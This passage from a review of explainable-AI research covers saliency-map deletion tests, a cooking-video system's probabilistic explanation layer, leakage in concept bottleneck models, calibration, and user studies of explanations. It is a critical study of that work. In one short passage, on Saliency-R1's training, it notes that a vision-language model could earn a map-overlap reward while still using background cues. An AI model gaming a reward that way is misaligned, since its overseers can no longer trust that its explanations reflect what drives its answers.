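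Whether a map was specific to one class made a larger difference. Grad-CAM explains one chosen class, such as "malignant", while plain attention maps are the same for every class. A deletion test that tracks confidence in one class therefore favours Grad-CAM. To compare the methods on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the maps of the gradient-based methods over all three classes. The table shows the deletion scores with attention masking.

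| Method | Map for one class | Map averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | – | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Attention Rollout | – | 0.413 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |

Grad-CAM fell from a tie for first place to last among the methods tested, only 0.037 ahead of a random order. The class-specific maps may therefore outperform plain attention more because they contain information about the class than because they trace the computation better. However, the averaged maps also use the absolute size of gradients, where the originals discard negative values, and this may explain some of Grad-CAM's drop.

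The paper gives two deletion scores for GMAR, another method that combines gradients with attention, apparently for the same setting. The scores are 0.412 and about 0.445, and the difference is larger than most of the gaps in the averaged comparison, so GMAR's position is uncertain.

The maps' appearance was a poor guide to their scores. In a malignant case, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, although their average scores differed widely. In a case without a lesion, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout produced clearly different maps despite their nearly equal scores. The study covers a single network of moderate accuracy, so the methods may well rank differently elsewhere. But one network is enough to show the study's main lesson about testing, that black patches can hide a difference that attention masking reveals.

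### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has no single class score to explain, so a saliency map must refer to a chosen token or combine the maps for several. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) computes each token's map from the contributions that image patches make directly to that token's score through the attention layers. This is fast because it reuses numbers the model has already produced, but it leaves out indirect contributions, in which one part of the model passes image information to another before it reaches the answer. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that slower methods may be more faithful.

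They compared their maps with six alternatives on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, using 1,000 images from each of three datasets. After each change to an image, they measured the probability the model assigned to its original answer, scaled so that the intact image scores 100 and a blank one scores 0. On photographs from the COCO dataset, removing the 5 per cent of pixels ranked highest lowered the score to 71 with their method, 76 with a version of LRP for transformers and 86 with Grad-CAM. Removing 30 per cent lowered it to 50, 53 and 78 respectively.

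The insertion test ranked the methods differently. With 15 per cent of the pixels restored, a method called TAM reached 24 and the new method only 14. At 30 per cent, these two and LRP were almost level at about 45. The new method is competitive on this model but has no general lead, and its developers ran the comparison themselves. Their table also lacks a random pixel order as a baseline. The breast MRI study shows that the same score can be impressive or worthless depending on what chance achieves.

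On the OpenPSG dataset, restoring the top 5 per cent of pixels gave a negative score for all seven methods, meaning that the model gave its original answer a lower probability than it did with a blank image. The LRP version had the lowest score at 5 per cent, −12, but the highest at 30 per cent, 40. A few isolated patches seem to mislead the model more than a blank image does, which is the same problem with unfamiliar inputs that earlier kinds of network had.

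Gong and colleagues also use the maps in training. People have drawn boxes around the parts of each image that matter for a question, and the model earns a reward for the share of the map's total that falls inside the box. They describe a high share as a sign of faithful reasoning, but it measures agreement with people, which an unfaithful map can also achieve. Training adds a further problem. The model may learn to rely on the right part of the image, as intended, or it may earn the reward while still using the background through indirect contributions that the map leaves out. After this training, overlap with the boxes cannot distinguish these outcomes, but covering the background and checking whether the answer changes could.

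## Tests of the probabilistic layer and its labels

Researchers test a saliency map by changing the network or the image and recording what happens to the map. The cooking system's developers report no comparable test of its explanation layer. They measured how often the layer's most probable labels match those of human annotators, which tests accuracy. Most of the evidence on whether labels mean what their names suggest comes from other systems.

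### Accuracy with and without the layer

Roy and colleagues compared the recognition network GoogLeNet alone, GoogLeNet with a static cutset layer that treats each frame separately, and the full system with the dynamic layer. They used the cooking videos from the TACoS dataset and Wetlab, a 57-label dataset of videos of technicians doing laboratory experiments.

The Jaccard index divides the number of labels that are both predicted and true by the number that are either predicted or true. If the annotators marked "cut, carrot, cutting board" and the system reports "cut, orange, cutting board", the index is 2/4, or 0.5. Hamming loss is the share of all labels, present or absent, that the system gets wrong, so lower is better. In this example the system gets 2 of 28 labels wrong, a loss of 0.07. For TACoS, the 2021 article by Roy and colleagues adds K-group scores, which appear to give the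 share of frames in which the system gets at least one, two or three labels right.

| Dataset and measure | Network alone | Static layer | Dynamic layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACoS, Jaccard index | 0.8608 | 0.8559 | 0.8674 |
| TACoS, Hamming loss | 0.1392 | 0.1286 | 0.1160 |
| TACoS, K-1 | 0.9335 | 0.9677 | 0.9687 |
| TACoS, K-2 | 0.8557 | 0.8998 | 0.9197 |
| TACoS, K-3 | 0.7918 | 0.7962 | 0.8168 |
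| Wetlab, Jaccard index | 0.6299 | 0.7564 | 0.8308 |
| Wetlab, Hamming loss | 0.0142 | 0.0118 | 0.0083 |

On the cooking videos, the static layer mainly reduces the share of frames with no correct labels, from 6.7 per cent for the network alone to 3.2 per cent. The share with all three labels right rises by less than half a percentage point, and the Jaccard index falls slightly. The dynamic layer is best on every measure, although its Jaccard index is only 0.0066 higher than the network's.

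The gains on Wetlab are much larger. The Hamming losses correspond to 0.81 wrong labels per frame for the network and 0.47 for the dynamic layer. The network makes more errors on Wetlab, which leaves a joint model more to correct. Roy and colleagues suggest that the network has more trouble there because the dataset has twice as many labels and its test tubes and bottles look alike, while the kitchen objects are easy to tell apart.

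The Hamming losses for TACoS are hard to reconcile with the Jaccard values. The number of wrong labels in a frame equals the Hamming loss times 28, the total number of labels. It also equals one minus the Jaccard index, times the number of labels that are predicted or true. For the network alone, the two reported values add up to exactly 1, so all 28 labels would have to be predicted or true in every frame with an error. For the layers, the number would be about 25. A frame normally has about three true labels, so the group probably computed at least one of the measures differently. The same calculation for Wetlab gives a plausible two to three labels per frame.

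### How far to trust the comparison

The two articles give different sources for the cooking test frames. In the 2020 study, Nourani and colleagues report training the network on 60,313 frames from 17 videos and testing it on 9,355 other frames from the same videos. The 2023 article gives the same frame totals but says the training frames came from 14 videos and the test frames from 3 others. The network's scores are identical in both articles, so they probably describe the same experiment, in which case one description must be wrong.

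The difference matters because neighbouring frames are almost identical. If the test frames came from the training videos, the network could have recognised a carrot partly because it had memorised that kitchen scene, and the scores would be weak evidence of how well it handles a new video. If they came from three separate videos, the scores measure performance on new videos, but only on those three. Either way, the 9,355 frames amount to far fewer than 9,355 independent observations.

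The dynamic layer's scores also vary between articles. The 2020 study reports a Jaccard index of 0.8687 and a Hamming loss of 0.1200, compared with 0.8674 and 0.1160 in a later article. Random sampling could explain this, but the difference in the Jaccard index is a fifth of the layer's lead over the network.

Wetlab is even smaller. Only six of its 12 videos had annotations, so the group trained on five and tested on the sixth. The improvement from 0.63 to 0.83 is too large to dismiss as sampling noise within that video, but the figure could be quite different with another technician or experiment.

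The comparison also does not show why the layer helps. A majority vote over neighbouring frames would remove many isolated errors without a joint model. Training 28 separate classifiers, each predicting one true label from all the network's outputs, might also be enough to learn which outputs are unreliable. The comparison includes neither of these simpler methods, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from modelling the labels jointly.

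### Better labels are not more faithful explanations

Roy and colleagues write that higher scores on their measures "ensure greater quality of explanations", because the scores concern the most probable triple in each frame, which determines the video segments the user sees. This is a fair argument if a good explanation means directing the user to the right part of the video.

The measures in the table score only the top triple, so they don't test fidelity, the ranked alternatives or the label scores. Two layers that agree on the top triple in every frame would have identical scores, even if one gives the second triple a probability of 0.40 and the other gives it 0.01. A user would conclude from the first layer that the system nearly chose another triple, and from the second that no alternative was close.

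The developers report no direct test of fidelity to the dynamic model, though one would be easy to run. They could repeat the inference with 10,000 particles instead of 100, which would cut the maximum standard error of a label score from 0.05 to 0.005, and count how often the ranking of triples changed.

### Labels that carry more than their names

Even an exact probability for "carrot" is a poor explanation if the variable called "carrot" also stands for something else. The best evidence on this problem comes from concept bottleneck models, in which a network first predicts labels that people can understand (the "concepts"), such as "bone spurs present" in a knee X-ray. A second predictor then computes the final answer, or target, from the predicted labels alone. This design is meant to ensure that the second predictor receives only the information about the image that the labels name.

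*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes leakage, in which a label's predicted value carries information beyond the label's meaning. Suppose the labels are "fur" and "tail" and the target is "cat" or "dog". Both animals have fur and a tail, so the labels cannot separate them. But the network may give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats, and the reverse for dogs. A second predictor that receives the probabilities can then identify the animal by comparing them. A person reading "fur 0.91, tail 0.89" would not know that the small difference decided the answer.

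The risk depends on how developers train the two parts. In joint training, they minimise the target error plus λ times the label error, so the network can reduce this total by encoding extra information about the target in the labels. In sequential training, they train the network on the labels first and then train the second predictor on the network's outputs. In independent training, they train the second predictor on the true labels, and it receives the network's outputs only when the system is in use.

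Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested the three methods by leaving only one label in the bottleneck. The models predicted a severity grade for osteoarthritis from 36,369 knee X-rays, and the full set had ten labels. One correct label should not be enough to predict the grade well. The table gives the root mean square error of the predicted grade, where lower is better.

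| Source of the grade | One label (range over the ten) | All ten labels |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True labels | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, any single predicted label gives the grade almost as accurately as all ten together, and much more accurately than the true value of that label. The predicted label was evidently carrying information about the grade itself. For the other two methods, the errors are close to those for the true labels, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only safe method. Here it raised the error with all ten labels only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44. With true labels the error was just 0.16, so this model's main weakness was recognising the labels.

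Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that sequential training can also leak information. They trained a model to tell odd from even digits through two labels, "is a four" and "is a five", after removing every four and five from the images. Both labels were therefore always absent, so their true values allowed only 50 per cent accuracy, the same as guessing, but the predicted probabilities gave 69 per cent. A network's probability for "four" depends on how far an image lies from its boundary between fours and other digits, so the probabilities show roughly where the image lies relative to other images, and the second predictor can use that information.

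Leakage gets worse when the vocabulary lacks a label that the target needs. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the target was whether at least two of three independent yes-or-no facts were true, but the model had labels for only two of the facts. Those two determine the answer when they agree, which happens half the time, and otherwise the answer depends on the missing fact. The best possible accuracy from the true labels is therefore 75 per cent, which a network trained on them reached. The jointly trained model exceeded 90 per cent because both of its labels also carried information about the missing fact. Adding a third, unnamed unit to absorb that information did not reliably help, since the unit matched the missing fact in only some runs.

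Accurate labels do not prevent leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to notice because it does not directly harm a model's performance, and proposes a way to measure it. The method selects the few labels whose true values correlate most weakly with the target, then trains two linear classifiers to predict the target, one from the true values of these labels and the other from their predicted values. If the second classifier does better, the predicted values contain information about the target that the true values do not.

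Some researchers doubt that leakage is always a fault, as the title of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) suggests. When the vocabulary is incomplete, the predictions may be accurate only because of leaked information. This is a problem for users who want to know the reason for an answer, because the explanation then gives the wrong one, but not for users who only want the right answer.

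### What carries over to ones and zeros

The cooking system differs from most of these models because its network passes only ones and zeros to the explanation layer. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) links leakage to unthresholded probabilities, and Havasi and colleagues also regard binary labels as resistant to it. Thresholding removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.89, for example, because both become 1. The two parts of the cooking system are also trained in sequence, so training does not reward the network for encoding extra information for the layer in its labels.

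It is uncertain whether the layer always receives ones and zeros. Roy and colleagues write in the conclusion of their 2021 article that the layer uses the network's estimates as "soft evidence", which would normally mean probabilities. But the 2020 and 2023 articles and the worked example in the 2021 article describe ones and zeros. If a version of the system did pass on probabilities, the evidence from the digit experiment would apply to it directly.

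Thresholding doesn't guarantee that labels have their usual meaning either. Mahinpei and colleagues made meaningless labels by drawing random flat boundaries through the space of possible images and labelling each image by the side it fell on. They trained two classifiers to tell whether a digit was even, one from the binary labels and the other from a network's soft predictions of those labels. The digits were 0, 1, 6 and 7, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

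| Number of random labels | Accuracy from binary labels | Accuracy from soft predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The soft predictions always did better because of leakage, but ten meaningless binary labels still gave 73 per cent. Labels can therefore be useful for prediction without describing anything a person would recognise, so the explanation layer's success with GoogLeNet's 28 outputs is no evidence that each output detects what it is named for.

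Because the layer trains on the network's outputs, it can also learn to use the network's mistakes as evidence. Suppose GoogLeNet tends to output "plate" when strong light falls on a carrot. The layer may then learn that "plate" without any object means a carrot. The layer would decide correctly, but an explanation such as "the system reported a carrot because the network detected a plate" would be misleading, since there was no plate.

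This damage affects only explanations that refer to the network's outputs. In an ordinary bottleneck model, the label shown to the user is the same number that feeds the next step, so any information encoded in it is part of what the user sees. In the cooking system, the user sees the layer's probability of "carrot". The layer computes this probability after receiving the network's labels, so it cannot carry hidden information into the same frame's decision. The dynamic layer does carry information between frames, but each particle passes it on as ones and zeros.

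### Right answers from wrongly grounded labels

A label can also stand for the wrong thing. Suppose a developer has no annotations for "peel" and "cut" and trains a network only through the rule that food is under preparation if someone is peeling or cutting it. A network that swaps the two labels would still satisfy the rule in every frame, so it would answer every question about preparation correctly but give the wrong explanation each time. Researchers who combine neural networks with logical rules call this a reasoning shortcut. Training on more videos would not remove it, because the two labels are interchangeable in the rule.

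The cooking system is largely safe from this kind of swap because annotators marked the actions, objects and locations in every training frame. A network that confused peeling with cutting would score badly in the ablation. A few annotated frames would also expose the swap in the rule-based system.

Even when a label is correct, the network may have predicted it from something other than the feature it names, and annotations cannot rule this out. Margeloiu and colleagues looked for this error by drawing saliency maps for single labels in a model that identifies 200 bird species through 112 labels. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and for "leg colour" none of their three saliency methods highlighted the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training, so leakage from the target cannot be the only cause.

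The likely explanation is that the dataset gives all birds of one species the same labels, so a network can learn to predict the wing pattern by recognising the species from any part of the body. A photograph of a bird with an unusual wing would show whether the network relies on the wing itself, but the dataset would give that bird the wrong label. Margeloiu and colleagues also warn that saliency methods may be unsuited to this task. Covering the wing and checking whether the predicted pattern changes would provide stronger evidence than the maps.

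*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) examines the same concern that networks may predict labels from features that merely accompany them. The concern applies fully to the cooking system, where boards accompany carrots. Thresholding cannot correct this fault because it arises before the threshold, and no query on the explanation layer can reveal it.

### What a score of 0.72 should mean

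Users will naturally read "with a probability of 0.72" as a statement about the video. That reading is right only if the score is calibrated, meaning that the label is present in about 72 per cent of the cases in which the system gives 0.72. An exact algorithm doesn't ensure this, because the model itself may be too confident.

To check calibration, one collects predictions on new videos, groups them by score and compares each group's average score with the share of cases in which annotators marked the label. A common summary is the expected calibration error,

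ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × |share present in group *b* − average score in group *b*|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of cases in the group and *n* the total. Suppose that 100 segments with scores around 0.9 contain a carrot in 80 cases, and another 100 with scores around 0.3 contain one in 30. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the error is 0.05. A low error is not enough by itself. If carrots appear in 40 per cent of all frames, a system that always answers 0.4 is perfectly calibrated and useless.

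Roy and colleagues describe the small classifiers inside the layer as calibrated, but they report no calibration check of the scores that users see. There is reason to expect those scores to be too high, because both stages appear to learn from the same training frames, and a network usually makes fewer mistakes on frames it has learned from. If the network's output "carrot" is right 98 per cent of the time on those frames but only 85 per cent on new videos, the layer will give it too much weight. The developers could avoid this by training the network on 13 of the 14 videos, recording its outputs on the remaining one, and repeating this for each video to produce the layer's training data.

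The dynamic layer has a similar problem across frames, because it is trained on the previous frame's true labels but runs on sampled ones. Wrongly sampling a carrot in one frame can therefore raise the probability of a carrot in the next by more than the sample's reliability justifies.

A calibration test must also compare the score with the quantity it predicts. As an average over a segment, a score of 0.72 for "carrot" predicts that the label applies in about 72 per cent of the frames. The probability that a carrot appears at some point in the segment is a different quantity, and would be 1 if the label were certain in 72 per cent of the frames and certainly absent from the others.

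Three test videos would be too few to check calibration precisely. If 50 independent segments had scores near 0.72, the observed share of correct labels would have a standard error of about 0.06, so even a perfectly calibrated system could easily show a share anywhere from 0.60 to 0.84. Checking each of the 28 labels separately would leave even fewer cases per label.

If a check found the scores too high, rescaling each label on its own could break the joint model. For example, lowering "carrot" to 0.65 while the triple "cut, carrot, cutting board" stays at 0.72 would make the triple more probable than one of its parts, which is impossible. The developers would have to retrain or adjust the joint distribution and recompute all the scores from it.

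### Joint models that see the image

Cutset networks are not the only way to model how labels combine. A typical concept bottleneck model predicts each label separately, given the image, so like GoogLeNet it cannot rule out impossible combinations. Havasi and colleagues correct this by predicting the labels one after another:

P(*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ | image) = P(*c*₁ | image) × P(*c*₂ | image, *c*₁) × … × P(*c*ₖ | image, *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ₋₁).

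Here each *c* is a yes-or-no label. Once the model has assigned the label "carrot", it can give "orange" a probability of 0. To predict the target, it samples several combinations of labels from this chain and averages the second predictor's outputs. The second predictor was trained on the true labels and receives only binary values, so it cannot use information encoded in label probabilities.

Every factor in the chain depends on the image itself, unlike in the cooking system's explanation layer. Two frames that GoogLeNet reduces to the same 28 ones and zeros could still receive different probabilities, so the probabilities can reflect how clearly a particular carrot appears. However, querying is slower and less exact because the factors are neural networks with no special structure. Computing the marginal of a late label therefore requires sampling or summing over all the earlier labels.

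Questions that fix a label's value are even harder. If "cutting board" comes last in the order, the model has already sampled "cut" and "carrot" before it reaches the label the user wants to fix. A correct answer must give more weight to samples that make a cutting board likely. Havasi and colleagues therefore use a modified sampling procedure when a person corrects a label. A cutset network computes the exact answer to the same question in linear time.

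In their abstract, they report that binary models with their changes are competitive with leaky ones at predicting the target, with much more accurate labels and better predictions after a person has corrected some of the labels. Modelling labels jointly therefore need not reduce accuracy much, which agrees with the cooking system's results. The comparison does not show how such a model would perform on video, or whether its probabilities would be well calibrated.

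### What a fixed vocabulary leaves out

The cooking system's designers chose its 28 labels before training, and every answer must use them. The tests used only videos whose labels were all in this vocabulary, so they could not show how much the restriction matters. If someone cuts a courgette and courgette is not among the seven object labels, the joint model still has to divide a probability of 1 among the combinations it knows. It may report a cucumber or no object at all, and neither the ranking nor the scores contain an entry for "something else".

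Havasi and colleagues propose a measure of how much a vocabulary misses for a given target. Their completeness score is

*C* = I(target; labels) / I(target; labels and image),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A score of 1 means that the image adds nothing once the labels are known. In the example with three facts and two labels, the target is equally likely to be true or false, so it has one bit of uncertainty. The two labels remove all of it half the time and none of it otherwise, or half a bit on average. If the image settles the answer, *C* is 0.5.

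The network can also add a few unnamed binary labels to hold information the vocabulary lacks. A user can include these labels for accuracy or average them out to get an answer based only on the named ones. The added labels are more transparent than leakage because they show that some of the information is unexplained, but they don't explain it. People may sometimes be able to recognise what an added label stands for and name it.

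Whether a set of labels is complete depends on the question. The cooking labels may be enough to find when someone cuts a carrot but useless for judging whether they hold the knife safely. Roy and colleagues limit the system to one person performing simple activities and leave counting questions, such as how many carrots are in the video, to future work. Adding a label for every such detail would mean annotating thousands of frames again.

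The vocabulary also limits which faults an explanation can express. If a reflection on the worktop makes GoogLeNet output "plate", the layer may rank a plate highly or correct the mistake, but its explanation cannot include the reflection. A saliency map can highlight the reflection because it covers the whole frame, but the viewer then has to work out what the highlighted patch is and why it matters.

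## Experiments with users of probabilistic explanations

An explanation limited to a fixed list of labels may still help someone find out what happened in a video. The cooking system's developers ran two experiments to test this. In the first, online workers checked the system's answers to yes-or-no questions. In the second, students used the system to find out whether kitchen staff were following a set of rules.

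### Checking the system's answers

In the simplest version of the first experiment, described in their 2023 article, Roy and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them into two groups of 40. Each person answered 20 questions about four cooking videos, such as whether someone cuts a carrot. Both groups could watch the videos and saw the system's answer to each question. One group also saw explanations, which consisted of marked video segments, the most likely combinations of labels and a score for each label. After each response, participants saw the correct answer, so they could learn how reliable the system was.

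The researchers chose the questions so that the system was right on 16 and wrong on 4. They put its normal accuracy above 92 per cent, so a typical set of 20 questions would contain only one or two errors. The table excludes two outliers that they removed from the group with explanations. The second and third rows are the error shares they report, divided by the share of questions on which the system was right or wrong.

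| Measure | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Users' errors, all questions | 9.74% | 13.12% |
| Users' errors when the system was right | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| Users' errors when the system was wrong | 21.7% | 18.8% |
| Agreement with the system | 78.95% | 74.38% |

The difference in overall error is statistically significant but small in absolute terms, at 1.9 wrong answers per person against 2.6. Someone who copied the system's answers would have made 4 errors, so both groups did much better than the system alone.

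The whole gain comes from the 16 questions that the system answered correctly, where people with explanations were less likely to reject its answer. On the four questions it answered wrongly, they accepted its answer slightly more often than people without explanations. Roy and colleagues suggest that the explanations created no unwarranted trust, because this difference is not significant. But four questions per person are a weak test. The standard deviations in the article imply a rough 95 per cent confidence interval from 7 percentage points fewer errors to 13 points more, so the explanations could still have increased over-reliance substantially.

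The effect on speed was much clearer, with explanations roughly halving the time users took to answer. The article gives an average "time per trial" of 517 seconds with explanations and 986 without, but these figures are almost certainly totals for all 20 questions, which makes about 26 and 49 seconds per question. At 986 seconds each, 20 questions would take about five and a half hours, yet the sessions lasted between 25 and 55 minutes, and the plot of the same data runs only to 80 seconds.

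The marked segments may explain both gains. If the system correctly answers "Yes" and marks a segment, the user can jump to it and see the carrot within seconds. Without the mark, the user has to search the video and may miss a brief action and reject a correct answer. Users can benefit from the marks without learning anything about how the system works.

Marked segments should also help users notice some of the system's mistakes. If it reports a cut carrot and the segment shows an orange, the user can see the error at once. A wrong "No" is harder to detect, because the system marks segments that only partly match the question, while the activity is somewhere else. Roy and colleagues do not separate these two kinds of mistake, so the figure of 21.7 per cent may combine a benefit for one kind with a harm for the other.

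### Explanations taken from other questions

The two groups appear to belong to a larger experiment with 160 workers, which Nourani and colleagues described in 2020. In their 2021 article, Roy and colleagues refer readers to that study for details of the two-group comparison, and the group sizes and session lengths match. The two articles therefore do not independently confirm each other.

The larger experiment had four conditions with 40 workers each. One group had only the video player, another also saw the system's answers, and a third saw the answers with the system's real explanations. The fourth group saw the same answers with explanations the model had produced for other questions. For example, a worker checking whether someone cuts a carrot might see segments and scores for a question about washing a cucumber. The researchers checked beforehand that the swapped explanations were not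 helpful by accident.

| Comparison | Errors | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Real explanations against answers only | Fewer | Shorter |
| Real explanations against video only | Fewer | Shorter |
| Swapped explanations against answers only | More | Shorter |
| Swapped explanations against video only | More | No significant difference |
| Real against swapped explanations | Fewer | No significant difference |
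| Answers only against video only | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The system's answers alone brought no significant improvement. This is understandable, because people can see for themselves whether someone cuts a carrot, and they still have to look if one answer in five is wrong. Only the real explanations made the system useful for this task.

Swapped explanations made participants work quickly but inaccurately. These participants also agreed with the system least often, while those given real explanations agreed most often. Nourani and colleagues conclude that poor explanations led users to distrust the system and hastily reject its answers, even correct ones. They rule out over-reliance on the answers because over-reliant users would have agreed with the system more.

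The results fit another account equally well. Suppose the system correctly answers "Yes" but marks a segment that shows someone at the sink. A user who trusts the mark will watch that segment, see no carrot and answer "No", contradicting the system's answer because they relied on its explanation. Such misdirection should cause errors mainly on questions whose correct answer is "Yes", whereas general distrust should lead people to reject correct answers of both kinds. Counting errors separately for the two kinds of question would show which account is better.

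The swapped explanations test only a crude failure of fidelity, because a user who knows nothing about the model can often tell that an explanation about cucumbers does not belong to a question about carrots. People rated the real explanations as helpful more often than the swapped ones, although the difference only just reached significance. The experiment does not show how users would respond to unfaithful explanations that are relevant and convincing, the kind Jacovi and Goldberg feared most.

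The later breakdown by Roy and colleagues also contradicts the suggestion by Nourani and colleagues that the real explanations helped participants identify the system's errors. People with explanations corrected 78 per cent of the system's wrong answers, compared with 81 per cent for people without them.

### Predicting what the system will do

The claim that explanations let users build a mental model of the system is stronger than the claim that they help people check answers. To test the stronger claim, Nourani and colleagues gave a further task to the three groups that had seen the system's answers. Participants predicted how the system would answer 20 new questions about new videos, without seeing any of its output.

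The groups did not differ significantly in how often their predictions were right, in how often they expected the system to be correct, or in their percentage estimates of its accuracy. Nourani and colleagues suspect that participants had seen too few mistakes to learn from, which is plausible after only four wrong answers. The task was also insensitive, because a participant who works out the true answer and assumes that the system will give it predicts correctly whenever the system is right, so only questions that the system gets wrong can reveal a better understanding of it.

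The first experiment had given everyone a fixed series of questions, so it had not tested whether users learn by posing many queries of their own. The group therefore designed a second experiment in which people could explore more freely. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, a journal article on the same data, that users probably need to explore an interface on their own terms and at their own pace before they form a mental model.

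In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), 110 students searched 30 videos presented as a week of surveillance footage from a restaurant kitchen. They had to decide whether the staff followed each of nine rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. For each rule, the students built queries from an action, an object and a location, and the system sorted the videos into matches and non-matches. This version of the system used 35 labels. Four rules involved labels it recognised well, four involved labels it recognised badly, and one was an attention check.

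The students were in four groups. About half saw explanations when they opened a video, and within each half, some students started with rules that exposed the system's strengths and the others with rules that exposed its weaknesses. Explanations did not significantly affect how many rules students judged wrongly or how long they took. Students with explanations made fewer queries per rule. One possible reading in the 2022 article is that they may have worked more efficiently, but they did not finish significantly faster.

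This experiment tested prediction more directly than the first. Each student saw 12 pairs of a query and a video frame and predicted whether the system would count the frame as a match. Students with explanations were right on 59.9 per cent of the pairs and those without on 60.1 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the reported standard deviations, runs from about −5 to +5 percentage points. Explanations may have helped slightly, but an average gain of more than about 0.6 correct predictions out of 12 is unlikely. This is stronger evidence than the first experiment's failure to find a difference, because it limits how large the benefit could have been.

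Students with explanations were nevertheless more confident in their predictions. The difference was clearest among those who had seen the system's weaknesses first, although in this group the students without explanations predicted no worse. Nourani and colleagues call this overconfidence and warn that explanations may make people believe they understand a model when they do not.

The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is not very strong. The overall effect on confidence is barely significant at the 5 per cent level, in a study that tested many outcomes. The researchers also compare average confidence with average accuracy, but do not report whether students were right more often when they were confident than when they were unsure.

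The design of the search tool may have made the system harder to understand than necessary. According to Nourani and colleagues, most queries produced a short list of matches and a long list of non-matches, so users could easily find false alarms but would probably overlook many activities that the system had missed. This would make it hard to reach the insight about oranges and cutting boards in Roy and colleagues' example, because the user has to come across oranges that the system missed, and those videos are in the long list. The group's later debugging tool displays both kinds of error, but it is meant for developers.

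The group has tested its claim about mental models twice and did not find better predictions either time. A longer study might still find that people learn to predict the system, since the students spent about 20 minutes on the rules and someone who uses such a system at work would see far more of its output.

### Order effects

The order of the rules affected students more than the explanations did. Students who began with the system's weaknesses made fewer errors on the rules than those who began with its strengths, by about half a standard deviation. But they also underestimated how accurately the system recognised the labels it was good at. Explanations did not measurably change the effect of order on errors, although the researchers had hypothesised that they would reduce it.

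Nourani and colleagues attribute the errors to over-reliance, arguing that students who first saw the system succeed kept trusting it when it began to fail. The evidence for this is indirect, because the error measure covers all the rules and does not record how often students accepted a wrong output. The researchers point out that students who saw strengths first also reported using the explanations more. The analysis behind this finding treats each student's three ratings as coming from three different people, which exaggerates the certainty of any difference between the groups.

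Fatigue could produce the same pattern. The rules about badly recognised labels may have been harder to check, and some students saw them first, with fresh attention, while the others reached them near the end. To separate the two explanations, one could give both groups the same neutral task before the hard rules, or record which of the system's wrong outputs each student accepted.

Later work found smaller effects of order in a different task. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) studied people who correct a model's explanations to help developers improve it. Across two experiments, a total of 713 participants saw blurred photographs containing a face, with a box that supposedly marked what had led an image classifier to detect it. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could decide exactly when it made mistakes.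 Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it to the right place.

In the first experiment, each participant judged 40 images, and the box was correct on 60 per cent of them. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40 per cent in the first half to 80 per cent in the second. For another it fell from 80 to 40 per cent, and for a third it stayed at 60. The second experiment had two sessions, and participants believed that the model had been updated in between. In the first session, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. In the second, 60 per cent were correct for every group.

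Order had a small effect on how far participants agreed with the model within a single session, but none between sessions. It had a small and inconsistent effect on the quality of their corrections, and none on their ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness. Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious obstacle to this way of improving models. They based their task on an earlier study by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, which also found no order effect on trust across sessions, although letting users correct the model lowered their trust in it.

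These results do not refute the kitchen study. As Pesenti and colleagues point out, the students in that study chose which videos to inspect and could not correct the system. In the face task, everyone had to judge every image, so a good first impression could not lead people to skip any. In a search through 30 videos, someone who trusts the system may never open the ones it lists as non-matches. Order may therefore matter mainly when people decide how much to check. The original effect, found in 110 students, may also have been partly due to chance, and only repeating the kitchen task could settle that.

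The face experiments leave open whether explanations make order effects better or worse, because every participant saw the boxes.

### Pointing in time against probabilities

In both cooking experiments, people saw either all three parts of an explanation or none, so the most direct evidence on which part helped comes from the students' ratings. The students reported using the video segments much more than the label combinations or the label scores, and they found the segments more helpful. These differences were among the largest in the study. However, people can misjudge what helps them, and using a button that moves the video to a new position is easier to remember than using a bar at the side of the screen.

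The time savings in the first experiment suggest the same conclusion. A marked segment reduces how much video a user has to watch. A score of 0.72 for "carrot" may make the user more willing to accept the system's answer, but it does not help them find the carrot. If users had saved time by trusting the scores and skipping the check, they should have made many more errors when the system was wrong. Their error rate in those cases rose by only 3 percentage points, but the confidence interval is wide, so this explanation remains possible.

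In the kitchen study, the thumbnails in the search results also showed students with explanations the most relevant frame of each video, while the other students saw the middle frame. A glance at the thumbnail may sometimes have been enough to check a match, so even the lower number of queries may have had little to do with the labels and probabilities.

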